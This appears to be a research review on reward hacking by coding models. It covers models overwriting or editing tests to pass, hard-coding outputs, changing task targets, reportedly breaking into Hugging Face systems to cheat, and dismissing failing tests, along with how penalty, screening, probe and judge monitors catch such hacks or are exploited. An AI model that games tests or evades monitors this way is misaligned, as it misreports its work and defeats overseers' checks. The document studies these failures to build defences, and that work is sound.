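In the MONA experiment, the researchers asked the model to write tests. A model can also supply a test that nobody asked for, if its code runs in the same program as the official test. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a training environment with this flaw. A small model learned to replace the official test with one it could pass.

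In Python, if a program defines two functions with the same name, the later definition silently replaces the earlier one. A grader might load its test function and then run the model's code. If that code defines a function with the same name, the grader calls the model's version.

The problems were 992 medium and hard exercises from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The model was told in each prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but not that it could redefine the function. An answer earned 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3.0 if it passed run_tests(), so a wrong solution with a replaced test earned the same 3.5 as a correct one. Unlike the MONA experiment, this one had no length penalty, so replacing the test increased the reward only when the model would otherwise have failed. That was most of the time, since its success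 rate before training was about 20%.

### From 0.09% to 79%

The first version of the experiment, published in December 2025, trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, for 200 steps. Before training, the model replaced the test or tried to in only 0.09% of its answers. Each training step used 256 answers, so an attempt would occur about once every four steps at that rate. This was often enough for the model to learn the hack in every run, after about 80 to 100 steps.

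By the end of training, 79% of the model's answers to unseen problems were wrong but passed a test the model had written. Another 14% were correct but still redefined the test. The researchers had changed the test function's name for this evaluation, so the model had learned more than to write a function called "run_tests".

Some of the replacement tests returned immediately without checking anything, and some printed the program's results without comparing them with the correct results. Others checked only the easy examples from the problem statement, or listed wrong expected outputs that matched what the model's incorrect program produced.

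The untrained model, given the same sentence mentioning run_tests(), wrote its own version only 0.09% of the time. This is evidence against the explanation that the trained model simply took the mention as a request to write one. Another model, trained with a prompt explaining that run_tests() raises an error whenever a test fails, still learned the hack but used it only about 21% of the time. One run is too few to tell whether the clearer prompt helped.

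### Why a penalty beat discarding the hacks

The researchers tried two ways of using a monitor that flags hacks. A *penalty* subtracts 3.0 from the reward of a flagged answer, while *screening* drops the answer from the training step. They still had the real tests, so they could begin with a perfect monitor, which flagged every answer that failed the real tests but passed the model's own.

In 2025, with three runs of each kind, the penalty kept hacking near 0% and screening kept it to 0.9%. But when Wong and colleagues repeated the screening experiment with ten runs of 400 steps, hacking took over in four of them, even though the monitor had removed every successful hack.

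The monitor had let through answers that replaced the test without meeting the definition of a hack:

| Answer | No monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the test alone, correct | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Leaves the test alone, wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Replaces the test, correct | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Replaces the test, wrong, passes its own test | 3.5 | 0.5 | discarded |
| Replaces the test, wrong, fails its own test | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

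Suppose that eight of the sixteen answers to a problem replace the test and eight leave it alone. In each set, one answer is correct and seven are wrong, and the seven wrong answers with replaced tests all pass them. With the penalty, each set earns one reward of 3.5 and seven of 0.5, an average of 0.875, so replacing the test gains nothing. Screening removes the seven hacks, so the only remaining answer with a replaced test is the correct one, which earned 3.5. The seven wrong answers that left the test alone still count, so that set still averages 0.875. Replacing the test then appears to always work, just as it does with no monitor.

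A monitor that flagged every attempt to replace the test would avoid this. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for such monitors in *HACKTRACE*, using a larger collection of coding attempts by Qwen3-8B. They trained some detectors to recognise only successful exploits and others to recognise any attempt at a shortcut. They then measured how often each detector scored an attempted shortcut above an honest answer to the same problem, where guessing would give a rate of 0.5. On problems with editable tests, the rate was 0.133–0.650 for detectors trained on successes and 0.962–0.998 for those trained on attempts. When they used their attempt-based detector as a penalty in training, the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%.

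### When the monitor makes mistakes

A developer who could recognise every hack would have little need for a monitor. The researchers reversed a random 10% or 30% of the perfect monitor's verdicts to see how much accuracy matters.

With 10% reversed, one hack in ten escapes the penalty and earns 3.5, while the rest earn 0.5, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt earns 0.5 plus 3.0 times its chance of success, minus an average of 0.3 for false alarms. The two averages are equal when that chance is 20%, so hacking still earns more on harder problems, which may be why one of the three penalty runs in 2025 ended up hacking. A penalty of 4.0 would lower the average for hacking to −0.1, below the average for an honest attempt that is certain to fail.

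By the same arithmetic, easier problems should reduce hacking, and they did. With no monitor, all the runs on the standard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of the runs on an easier set.

Larger penalties have a drawback too. Wong and colleagues tried a penalty that grew with the monitor's suspicion score, up to twice the reward for a correct answer. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped solving problems and produced empty or trivial answers that the monitor did not flag.

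An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of this kind of hack. When used as a penalty, it kept hacking at 0% in all three runs, even though it was right only about 80% of the time. One of its screening runs failed. The 2026 paper mostly used a probe trained on general examples of deception, and most of its penalty runs ended in hacking. A probe trained on the hack itself worked again. The 2025 result therefore seems to have depended on knowing the hack beforehand, and a developer who knows about this hack can simply close the loophole.

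For probes, Wong and colleagues now recommend screening, with a threshold sensitive enough to also catch many unsuccessful attempts. Penalties taught the model to change the internal activity that the probe read, but screening did not.

In 2025 the language-model judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, which classified 67% of answers correctly on a test set but only about 50% during training. The penalty still gave some protection because the judge caught roughly 85 to 95% of the hacks, though it also raised many false alarms. With screening, two of three runs ended in hacking. In 2026 a larger judge started out 86% accurate, and most runs trained against it hacked anyway. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well or better. Their errors were random, so the model had no pattern to learn, whereas a real judge repeats the same kinds of mistake and the model can learn to exploit them during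 training.

False alarms also reduce coding skill. The whole answer shares one score, so a mistaken penalty discourages the sound code in it too, whereas mistaken screening only loses an example. In 2025, at equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties. But screening can remove too many answers. In one run, the monitor discarded more than half of them, and the few hacks it missed then dominated the rest. In 2026, models penalised by the general probe ended slightly worse at coding than before training, and those penalised by the judge only slightly better.

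The researchers also tried *inoculation prompting*, which needs no monitor. The developer adds an instruction during training that invites the model to exploit loopholes, then removes it afterwards, hoping the model learns to hack on request rather than as a habit. In these experiments, the method gave modest protection that varied widely between runs, and the most protective prompt also damaged coding skill the most. Rogero reports better results for a different goal, stopping a model that hacks its tests from becoming deceptive in other ways. Nobody understands well why inoculation prompting works.

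### Hidden tests, edit checks and judges

The same detection methods can also check agents already in use. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three commercial coding agents from 2025 a folder for each of 154 hard programming problems. Each folder held the problem, some of its tests and the script that ran them, and the agent could edit any of these files. The researchers withheld up to ten tests per problem, then compared three detectors and reviewed the flagged cases themselves.

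*Hidden tests* flag a solution as suspicious when it passes all the visible tests but fails a hidden one. This happened 14 times. Seven of those solutions were hacks, three were heuristics (shortcuts that work on many inputs but not all), and four were honest solutions that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. This comparison did not flag some other cases. Three heuristics from Claude Code passed every visible and hidden test. In other cases, the same agent wrote a few expected answers into its program but still failed the visible tests, so the comparison did not apply.

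*A check for edited test files* found one real modification, by Gemini CLI, whose solution was correct and so passed the hidden tests. It also flagged several deletions by the same agent, which was apparently cleaning up after its code had passed. The check is very easy to run, but it cannot detect answers hard-coded into the solution.

*Language-model judges* did best. Among 308 solutions, 12 of them confirmed hacks, GPT-5 missed no hacks on the clearly specified problems and raised one false alarm. On the nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers or contained errors, it missed two hacks and raised two false alarms, most of them debatable. But each judge was given only the problem and the final solution, so an agent could get past it by weakening the test script and submitting ordinary-looking code. The edit check is therefore still worth running.

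The true error rates are probably higher than these. The reviewers examined 27 flagged cases and spot-checked others, so a hack that every detector missed could have gone uncounted. Gabor and colleagues also expect judges to do worse on large software projects than on short contest problems. Nobody had trained these agents against the judges, and the LeetCode monitors failed when agents were trained against them.

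### Taking the test out of the agent's reach

A simpler remedy for the LeetCode flaw is to close the loophole. When the researchers did this and trained the same model on the same problems, it hacked about 0% of the time and became better at coding. A developer can close the loophole by running the official tests in a separate process that the submitted code cannot alter. For agents that work with files, the grader can make the test files read-only or restore the originals before scoring, as some self-play systems do.

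The protection has to cover everything that defines success, including the task itself. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained models on an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each model could rewrite both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the code that checks the answer. Most of the eight models trained directly on the game learned to play properly. One 3-billion-parameter model learned to change the target to a number it could reach and never touched the checker, so locking the checker would not have stopped it. A 7-billion-parameter model cheated only after it had imitated example solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated. It then cheated on 96% of puzzles, always by rewriting the checker, which a lock would have prevented.

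Isolating the tests also doesn't prevent hacks within the solution itself. In the *HACKTRACE* data, when the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of its cheating attempts changed them. When the tests were read-only, the model could still write expected outputs into its program or add special cases for the inputs it had seen.

More capable agents may attack the barrier itself. Rogero describes agents that lost access to certain GitHub commands and looked for others that did the same job. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned. Isolating a test from agents like these is a computer security problem, and preventing them from redefining run_tests() is only a small part of it.

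Still, isolating the test function is clearly useful here, because the test belongs to the developer and the agent should not change it. In the MONA experiment, the model did not break this rule when it wrote ten identical tests, and locking the test file would only have prevented it from doing its task.

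## How much does passing its own tests say about a coding agent's work?

Passing its own tests is very little evidence that a coding agent's work is correct, according to two large studies from autumn 2026. In the experiments of the last two sections, training rewarded a model for passing a test that it had written or replaced. In these two studies, researchers graded the agents only with hidden tests, so the agents gained nothing from passing their own. The results therefore show how weak self-testing is before a reward for passing makes it worse.

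### A passing run barely predicts success

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents on 73 tasks drawn from real software projects. Each task develops one feature over two to ten stages, with 263 stages in total. In one task, the agent first adds a function that starts a job, then one that starts a job and waits for it to finish, and then lets jobs take files as input. At each stage the agent gets a description with acceptance criteria and builds on its own earlier code. Hidden tests then check the new behaviour, but the agent never learns the result.

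The agents ended 73.8% of stages with a passing test run, which could include the project's existing tests as well as their own. Of these stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of stages that ended with a failing run and 50.4% of all stages. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, the rate was 68.6% after a passing run and 68.1% after a failing one.

The result of the previous stage predicted whether an agent would pass the next one much better than the agent's own tests did. Agents passed 70.2% of the stages that followed a success, but only 22.6% of those that followed a failure. When the agent's own tests also passed, these rates rose only to 71.3% and 24.5%. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

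### What a reward for passing would pay for

Suppose a developer used these passing runs as a reward. Out of 1,000 stages, the rates above give the following counts.

| Last test run | Correct stages | Incorrect stages | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 389 | 349 | 738 |
| Failed, missing or unclear | 115 | 147 | 262 |
| **Total** | **504** | **496** | **1,000** |
| **Share that would earn the reward** | **77%** | **70%** | **74%** |

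The reward would go to 77% of correct stages and 70% of incorrect ones. Under the group method from the first section, if half the attempts at a stage are correct, the average reward is about 0.74 and the standard deviation 0.44. Correct attempts score +0.08 on average and incorrect ones −0.08. A reward from the hidden tests would give them +1 and −1. Training on the agent's own tests would still favour correct code, but less than a tenth as strongly.

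Rewarding an agent for passing its own tests would favour easy tests more strongly than correct code. An incorrect attempt earns 0.70 on average. By these figures, correct code would raise that by 0.07, to 0.77, while a test that always passes would raise it by 0.30, to 1.

This calculation is rough because it pools ten agents and treats a difference between stages as the effect of fixing the code. The comparison within stages is only slightly more favorable to self-testing. When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, 52.9% succeeded after a passing run and 47.9% after a failing one.

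### Dismissed failures and misread requirements

A failing run rarely led to a repair. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing run, the agents stated that the failure was unrelated to their work or predated it. They could have checked this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but they did so in only 23 of the 321 cases. Some of the dismissals were probably right, since 45% of the stages with failing runs passed the hidden tests. But an agent that may decide which failures count can just as easily dismiss a failure from a useful test.

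More thorough tests helped somewhat. The agents passed 54.9% of stages when their checks covered every acceptance criterion, compared with 42.1% when the checks covered only some. Even when the checks covered every criterion, 45% of stages failed, often because of an error from an earlier stage.

Wang and colleagues examined 239 failures in which the agent had checked every criterion and its tests had passed. To exclude errors inherited from earlier stages, they included only failures at a first stage or after a successful one. In 54.4% of them, the agent had got the logic wrong or misread the description. A test can cover the right requirement and still check for the wrong result, as in the shared misreading described earlier. In another 24.3%, the agent had missed a case or finished only part of the work.

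The first author examined 60 failures on the hidden tests. In each one, the agent could have known the first expectation that its code violated. A description stated it outright in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in the other 14.

Self-written tests also miss some simple mistakes. In 18% of failed stages, the hidden tests did not compile, most often because the agent had left out a required name or used the wrong types. An agent's own test calls a function by whatever name the agent gave it, so the test passes anyway.

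### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found an even weaker link over longer stretches of work. Its benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests each, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous one. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test.

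Ten models completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. The drop came mainly from mistakes that nobody had caught, rather than from bad code. When earlier work had passed the hidden tests, agents built on their own code almost as successfully as on the developers' code.

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions, so a user who saw a passing run would have little more reason to trust the code. If passing runs were rewarded, about 61% of successful submissions and 59% of failed ones would receive the reward.

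In a separate sample of 300 failed and 300 successful requests, agents had written tests for 21.7% of the failures and 10.0% of the successes. This is probably because agents write tests more often when a request is hard, not because writing tests causes failure. In at least 43 of the 300 failures, the agent's own test output had listed a test that later failed in grading, and the agent submitted its work with that test still failing.

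A chain's first failure was most often the agent breaking something that already worked. In one chain, GPT-5.6 added three labels that a programmer can attach to a function to turn it into a command. Two of them also worked when used alone. The next request, made in a new conversation, was to let programmers combine the labels. GPT-5.6 saw that the labels were only one commit old and concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve. After it rewrote them, those two no longer worked alone. All 41 application tests it could see passed, as did the hidden test for the new request, but two hidden tests from the previous request failed.

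The hidden tests also have flaws. A model that reran disputed cases attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests to hidden tests that were stricter than the description or conflicted with it. No human checked those labels. If they are roughly right, faulty hidden tests may have caused about a sixth of the apparent failures, which would make the agents' tests look a little worse than they are.

### What one outside message added

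Cuadron and Gupta then reran the chains with one change. After each failed request, they told the agent that verification had failed, without naming the failing test, and gave it one chance to repair its work. The average completion rate rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model.

The models repaired 8 to 30% of newly failing tests by the next request without the message, and 28 to 60% with it. Starting a fresh conversation on the same broken code without the message did not help, so the improvement came from learning that something was wrong. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, its next request failed no more often than after work that had been right all along.

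The agent made these repairs without being told which part was wrong, and the share of chains in which it broke something that had worked rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. In a related experiment with GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the message without those names.

The message came from a hidden test suite, which most developers don't have. The message's success shows that the agents could fix a fair share of their mistakes once they knew about them, and that their own tests had missed those mistakes.

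### Suites that reject correct code

Cuadron and Gupta also measured how valid and how discriminating self-written tests are. They had four models each write test suites from the description alone, then ran the suites on the developers' correct code and on wrong attempts at the same request.

| Model | Suites that accept correct code | Suites that reject wrong code | Projects with wrong code to test |
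|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |

The first column gives the firmer result. The best model's test suites rejected correct code 44% of the time, and the other models' suites rejected it more than half the time. These low acceptance rates are consistent with *Judging Is Not Enumerating*.

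The second column is based on very few projects, because the researchers could measure it only where the model had produced a wrong attempt. For Fable 5, the 95% confidence interval is 1% to 29%. Its suites seem to have accepted wrong code more often than correct code, as one would expect if the model misread a request the same way when writing the code and the tests, but seven projects are too few to establish that.

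Agents finish most of their work with a passing test run, even though suites this unreliable should fail often. This is probably because when an agent's code and test disagree, it edits one of them until the test passes. A test can pass when both it and the code are wrong, and getting it to pass is easier than making both correct.

Having a second model do the testing did not solve the problem. In another experiment, ten models reviewed pairs of finished implementations, one correct and one wrong, without knowing which was which. They could write and run their own tests. The correct version passed those tests and the wrong one failed them in only 2 to 13% of pairs.

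### Telling agents to write more tests, or fewer

If self-written tests are this weak, agents that write many of them should do no better than agents that write few. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models from 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from Python projects. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

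That comparison mixes testing habits with general ability, but even within a single model, writing tests was a poor predictor of whether it solved a problem. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote tests for 97.5% of the problems it solved and 97.8% of those it didn't.

Many of these files did little testing. For each problem it solved with the help of test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements that print a value and 5 that check one. A printed value can help an agent understand a program, but the agent has to read it and judge whether it is right. A file that only prints values will finish without an error unless the program crashes, so a reward that counted this as a pass would go to almost any program.

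Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions for four of the models:

| Model | New instruction | Problems solved before | Problems solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new test files | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new test files | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300 | 291 |

When told to write tests, GPT-5.2 went from no test file to at least one on 466 of the 500 problems. It solved 27 problems that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. None of the four differences is statistically significant. The two models told to stop writing tests read 49% and 33% fewer tokens and lost few solutions.

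This doesn't prove that the tests were useless. Both of those models solved slightly fewer problems, and for Kimi K2 Thinking the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests and try small pieces of code without saving them to a file. Each model attempted each problem only once per instruction, so small effects would be hard to detect.

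A passing test run may be more useful for deciding when to stop. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed recorded agent runs on the same benchmark and scored the unfinished patches with hidden tests. Qwen3.6-27B, using a simple agent program called mini-SWE-agent, ran another 18 commands after its first passing test run. In 80 to 87% of these cases, it then submitted the patch it already had. Stopping once the same patch had passed twice cut the cost by 23% and lowered the share of solved problems by 1.0 percentage point, although the results could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

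The rule works there because the agent seldom changes its patch after a pass, whether or not the patch is right. In another agent program, the same model changed its patch after the stopping point in 40% of runs instead of 10%, and the rule lowered the score by 2.8 points instead of 0.3. A passing test can therefore be a reasonable signal to stop even when it is poor evidence that the patch is correct.

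### The tests agents leave in real projects

Benchmarks have hidden tests, but most real projects do not, so field studies have to use other measures. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) examined 4,882 changes that five coding agents proposed to open-source projects. Of those that altered the program itself, 49.6% also added or altered tests.

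The researchers then measured coverage, the share of the agent's new lines that the tests run, with and without the agent's own tests. They could do this only for accepted changes that they could still build and run. In Java, the agents' tests raised coverage from 70.5% to 86.1%, and in Python from 24.8% to 34.5%. Only 35.9% of the Java changes with tests and 22.5% of the Python ones showed any gain.

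In Java, many of the changes without a gain in test coverage could not have had one, because existing tests already ran every new line. In Python, 74.8% of the changes without a gain added tests that never ran the lines the agent had just written. In both languages, tests missed more than 80% of the new lines that handle errors.

Low coverage is good evidence that tests are weak, because they can't find a bug in a line they never run. High coverage is only mild evidence that they are strong.

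*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared what tests check in 179,732 Python test files written by agents and 24,941 written by people. It counted a check as strong if it required something specific, such as an exact value, and weak if it required only that a result exist or be true. Of the agents' checks, 85.4% were strong, compared with 88.1% of people's. Agents also tried a wider range of awkward inputs. For example, 27.7% of their files used zero as an input, while 11.2% of people's files did.

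This comparison is unreliable. The analysis program could not recognise the style of check used in pytest, a popular Python testing tool. It found checks in only 1,730 of the human files, about 7%, and Jhanglani and colleagues concede that this invalidates a direct comparison. They also didn't run the tests for these results, so a strong check with the wrong expected value would count in the agent's favour, even though hidden tests in the other studies often exposed this error.

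Companies can get useful tests from models by filtering the output. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of industrial evidence, describes a system at Meta that generated tests for Instagram's existing code. Of these tests, 75% compiled, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage, and the system recommended only tests that cleared such checks. Requiring a test to pass makes sense when the code already works for millions of users, but when an agent has just written the code, this filter would discard the tests that found bugs in it.

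### Lack of skill or lack of incentive?

None of these studies rewarded an agent for passing its own tests, so unlike the MONA experiment, they don't show that such a reward corrupts tests. Most of the weaknesses they found look like lack of skill. The agents misread requirements, forgot behaviour from earlier requests and tested the wrong lines, and none of these mistakes helped them pass the hidden tests.

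However, the studies can't rule out the influence of incentives from earlier training. Companies rarely publish the rewards they used, and some of these models may have learned to finish on a passing run because earlier training rewarded it. That could explain why they readily dismiss failing tests, but they could also have learned to do so by imitating impatient programmers.

Agents can also tailor their work to a test without new training. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that had to write a software library and could check their work against the graders' tests. They satisfied the tests with a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing.

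In the closest experiment to training on self-tests, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models to stop at the point where their recorded runs had passed their own tests twice on the same patch. This cut costs by 30% and lowered the share of solved problems by 1.2 percentage points, though the estimate of that loss is imprecise. The models learned to imitate a stopping point and received no extra reward for passing, so the training did not directly encourage them to write easier tests.

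If a developer uses such a reward, the policy's lack of skill at writing tests makes the reward a poor measure of correct work from the first training step. Training could also reinforce the weak tests that the policy already writes.

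## When can self-written tests tell right code from wrong?

When an agent writes one program and a few tests for it, passing those tests is weak evidence that the program is correct. But a model can write dozens of each for the same problem and run every program on every test. The pattern of passes and failures can then show which program is right, even when many of the tests are wrong. If the programs and tests contain the same mistakes, however, the results can strongly favor a wrong program.

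### Choosing a program by agreement

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had a model write 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each problem in a set of short Python exercises. Their method groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, scores each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they pass, and picks a program from the highest-scoring group. In one example, the task is to square a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, so their group scores 6. A third program passes four tests, but no other program passes the same four, so it scores 4 and is not picked.

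With the strongest model tested, choosing a program by agreement instead of at random raised the success rate from 47.0% to 65.8%. Ten tests per problem were enough to reach 56.5%. On a set of hard contest problems, the method only raised the success rate from 0.7% to 2.1%.

The method assumes that the programs and tests are independent samples, and that two wrong programs rarely behave alike. With a weaker model, it ranked a wrong group of programs first on 53 of 164 problems even though the model had also written a correct program. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these cases to the model misunderstanding the problem. One problem was to sort a list in ascending or descending order depending on the sum of its first and last values. Four programs added up the whole list instead, and they outranked three that correctly used only those two values.

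### The condition for more tests to help

CURE, the 2025 system in which one model learns to write both code and tests, uses a simpler rule and picks the program that passes the most tests. Wang and colleagues worked out when this rule can be trusted. They describe a test run with four pass probabilities, where the first digit gives the program's correctness and the second the test's validity:

| | Valid test | Invalid test |
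|---|---|---|
| Correct program passes with probability | p₁₁ = 1 | p₁₀ = 0 |
| Wrong program passes with probability | p₀₁ | p₀₀ |

A low p₀₁ means the valid tests are good at distinguishing right code from wrong. A high p₀₀ means wrong programs and invalid tests tend to make the same mistakes. pᵤ is the share of tests that are valid.

Now compare a correct program with a wrong one on a single test. The correct program gains a point on its rival if the test is valid and the rival fails it, which has probability pᵤ(1 − p₀₁). It loses a point if the test is invalid and the rival passes it, which has probability (1 − pᵤ)p₀₀. Its average gain per test is therefore

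μ = pᵤ(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − pᵤ)p₀₀

After m tests, the correct program leads by mμ points on average, while random fluctuations grow only with the square root of m. As the model adds tests, the chance that the correct program leads therefore approaches 1 if μ is positive and 0 if μ is negative. Wang and colleagues prove that, for positive μ, the correct program fails to lead with probability at most exp(−μ²m/8).

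*B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) had already used the same probabilities to analyse rules for choosing programs. For one early code model, it measured pᵤ = 0.3, p₀₁ = 0.4 and p₀₀ = 0.1, which gives μ = 0.18 − 0.07 = 0.11. So counting passes can work even when 70% of the tests are invalid, as long as wrong programs seldom pass the invalid tests.

### Useful tests, trivial tests and shared errors

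The table applies the formula to three invented sets of tests. The last two columns give the number of tests needed for the correct program to lead with 95% probability, first from the exponential bound and then from a direct calculation.

| Tests | pᵤ | p₀₁ | p₀₀ | μ | Needed, by the bound | Needed, calculated directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 114 | 6 |
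| Trivial | 1 | 0.95 | none invalid | 0.05 | 9,587 | 59 |
| Shared errors | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.15 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

For the useful tests, μ is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.46. The trivial tests are all valid, but a wrong program fails only one in twenty, so μ is 0.05. The bound greatly overstates how many trivial tests are needed. A wrong program can tie with the correct one only by passing all m tests, and the chance of that is 0.95^m, which falls below 5% at 59 tests. That is about ten times the number of useful tests needed, which a developer might accept if each test takes little compute.

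With shared errors, μ is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.9 = −0.15. Running more tests makes the ranking more decisive but less accurate, with the correct program leading 30% of the time after one test and less than 4% of the time after a hundred.

The theorem compares only two programs, but a developer may be choosing among dozens. Chen, Hong and colleagues prove that if the number of tests stays fixed, the accuracy of counting passes falls to zero as the number of wrong programs grows, because one of them eventually passes the most tests by chance. If μ is positive, adding tests can prevent this. By the exponential bound, guarding against fifteen wrong programs takes only about twice as many tests as guarding against one. CodeT's method becomes more accurate with more programs if enough of them are correct. Otherwise, its accuracy also falls to zero.

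### How shared misreadings break the theorem

The proof assumes that tests are drawn independently, so a program's result on one test doesn't predict its result on the next. For a sorting function, the do-nothing program passes every test whose input is already sorted. If the model writes only such tests, p₀₁ is 1 for this program, and it ties with the correct sort however many tests there are. Nunez and Najafirad call a milder version of this "concentration bias", in which tests sampled from a model cluster on the most typical inputs. Ten near-copies of a test are counted as ten votes, although together they provide about as much information as a single test.

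Misreadings do more damage because they affect programs and tests in the same way. Suppose a problem asks for the numbers in a list "without repeats", meaning the ones that occur only once, but a model often misinterprets this as one copy of each number. Many of its tests will then expect [1, 3] for the input [3, 1, 3] instead of [1]. A program with the same misreading passes all of those tests, so p₀₀ is close to 1 for that program, even if it is close to 0 for a program that just has a bug.

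*CoSPlay* (2026), a method for improving code and tests together without training, lists three ways generated tests fail. They can have wrong expected outputs, fail to separate the candidates, or agree with wrong code by coincidence. These correspond to a low pᵤ, a high p₀₁ and a high p₀₀. Only a high p₀₀, combined with a fair number of invalid tests, can make μ negative. Chen, Hong and colleagues found that p₀₀ was near zero on most problems for five models, but μ can still be negative on the others.

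Averaging μ over many problems can hide those exceptions. Suppose μ is 0.46 on 80% of problems and −0.15 on the rest. The average is 0.34, well above zero. But the success rate approaches only 80% as the number of tests grows, because the wrong program wins more and more reliably on the other 20% of problems. A developer should therefore estimate μ separately for each problem, which is possible only where somebody knows the right answer.

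If the model sees its code before it writes the tests, the tests are more likely to share the code's errors. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests written after faulty code detected only 14% of faults, significantly fewer than tests written independently. CodeT and CURE avoid this by generating tests from the problem description alone. But the same model reads the description both times, so it can misread it the same way in the code and the tests, even when the two are sampled independently.

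### How CURE scores a test

CURE turns μ into a reward for each test. The model writes sixteen programs and sixteen tests for each problem, and trusted tests supplied with the problem determine which programs are correct. A self-written test that accepts every correct program earns a point for each wrong program it rejects, but a test that rejects any correct program loses a point for each wrong program it accepts.

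The table below shows how this works for a problem with six correct programs and ten wrong ones. The last column gives the simpler reward that Wang and colleagues warn against, which is 1 whenever all the correct programs pass.

| Test | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | CURE's reward | Simpler reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and discriminating | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 | 8 | 1 |
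| Valid but trivial | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeats a common mistake | 0 of 6 | 7 of 10 | −7 | 0 |
| Expects an answer that no program gives | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |

A trivial test earns nothing, which becomes a penalty once the algorithm subtracts the group's average. If eight of the sixteen tests are discriminating and eight are trivial, the average reward is 4, and the discriminating tests score +1 and the trivial ones −1. With the simpler reward, all sixteen would earn 1, so the model would learn nothing from the problem.

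However, the penalty for a trivial test depends on the other tests it is averaged with. If the other half of the tests repeated the common mistake, the average would be −3.5 and training would favour the trivial tests. That is reasonable as a first step, since a useless test is better than a misleading one, but the reward teaches a model to move beyond trivial tests only if the model sometimes writes good ones.

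Wang and colleagues compared the two rewards by training a 14-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with each. With the simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of valid tests and 14.7% of invalid tests. With CURE's reward, they passed 36.5% and 9.1%. If 70% of the tests were valid under both rewards, μ would be 0.36 with the simpler reward and 0.42 with CURE's, and by the bound the developer would need about a quarter fewer tests with CURE's. The improvement is moderate because the simpler reward did not lead to a collapse into trivial tests, at least within 100 steps.

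### What CURE achieved, and with whose tests

CURE rewards programs only for passing trusted tests. CURE also uses those tests to determine which programs count as correct when it scores a self-written test. Neither safeguard would exist if the model had only its own tests.

With these protections, training improved both the models' tests and their programs. Wang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 4,500 contest problems and evaluated them on five benchmarks. Averaged over both models, the share of valid tests rose by 37.8 percentage points and the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 5.3. When each model wrote sixteen programs and chose one using sixteen of its own tests, the share solved rose by 9.0 points. On one set of contest problems, the 14-billion-parameter model's share of valid tests rose from 20.7% to 82.3%, and its success rate when choosing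 among sixteen programs rose from 12.5% to 25.9%. The figures for choosing among programs come from a single run per benchmark.

That 9.0-point gain comes from both better programs and better tests. Training only the coding role did not make the tests more accurate, so the model improved less at choosing among its own programs. This is good evidence that a model can learn to write tests that help with this choice.

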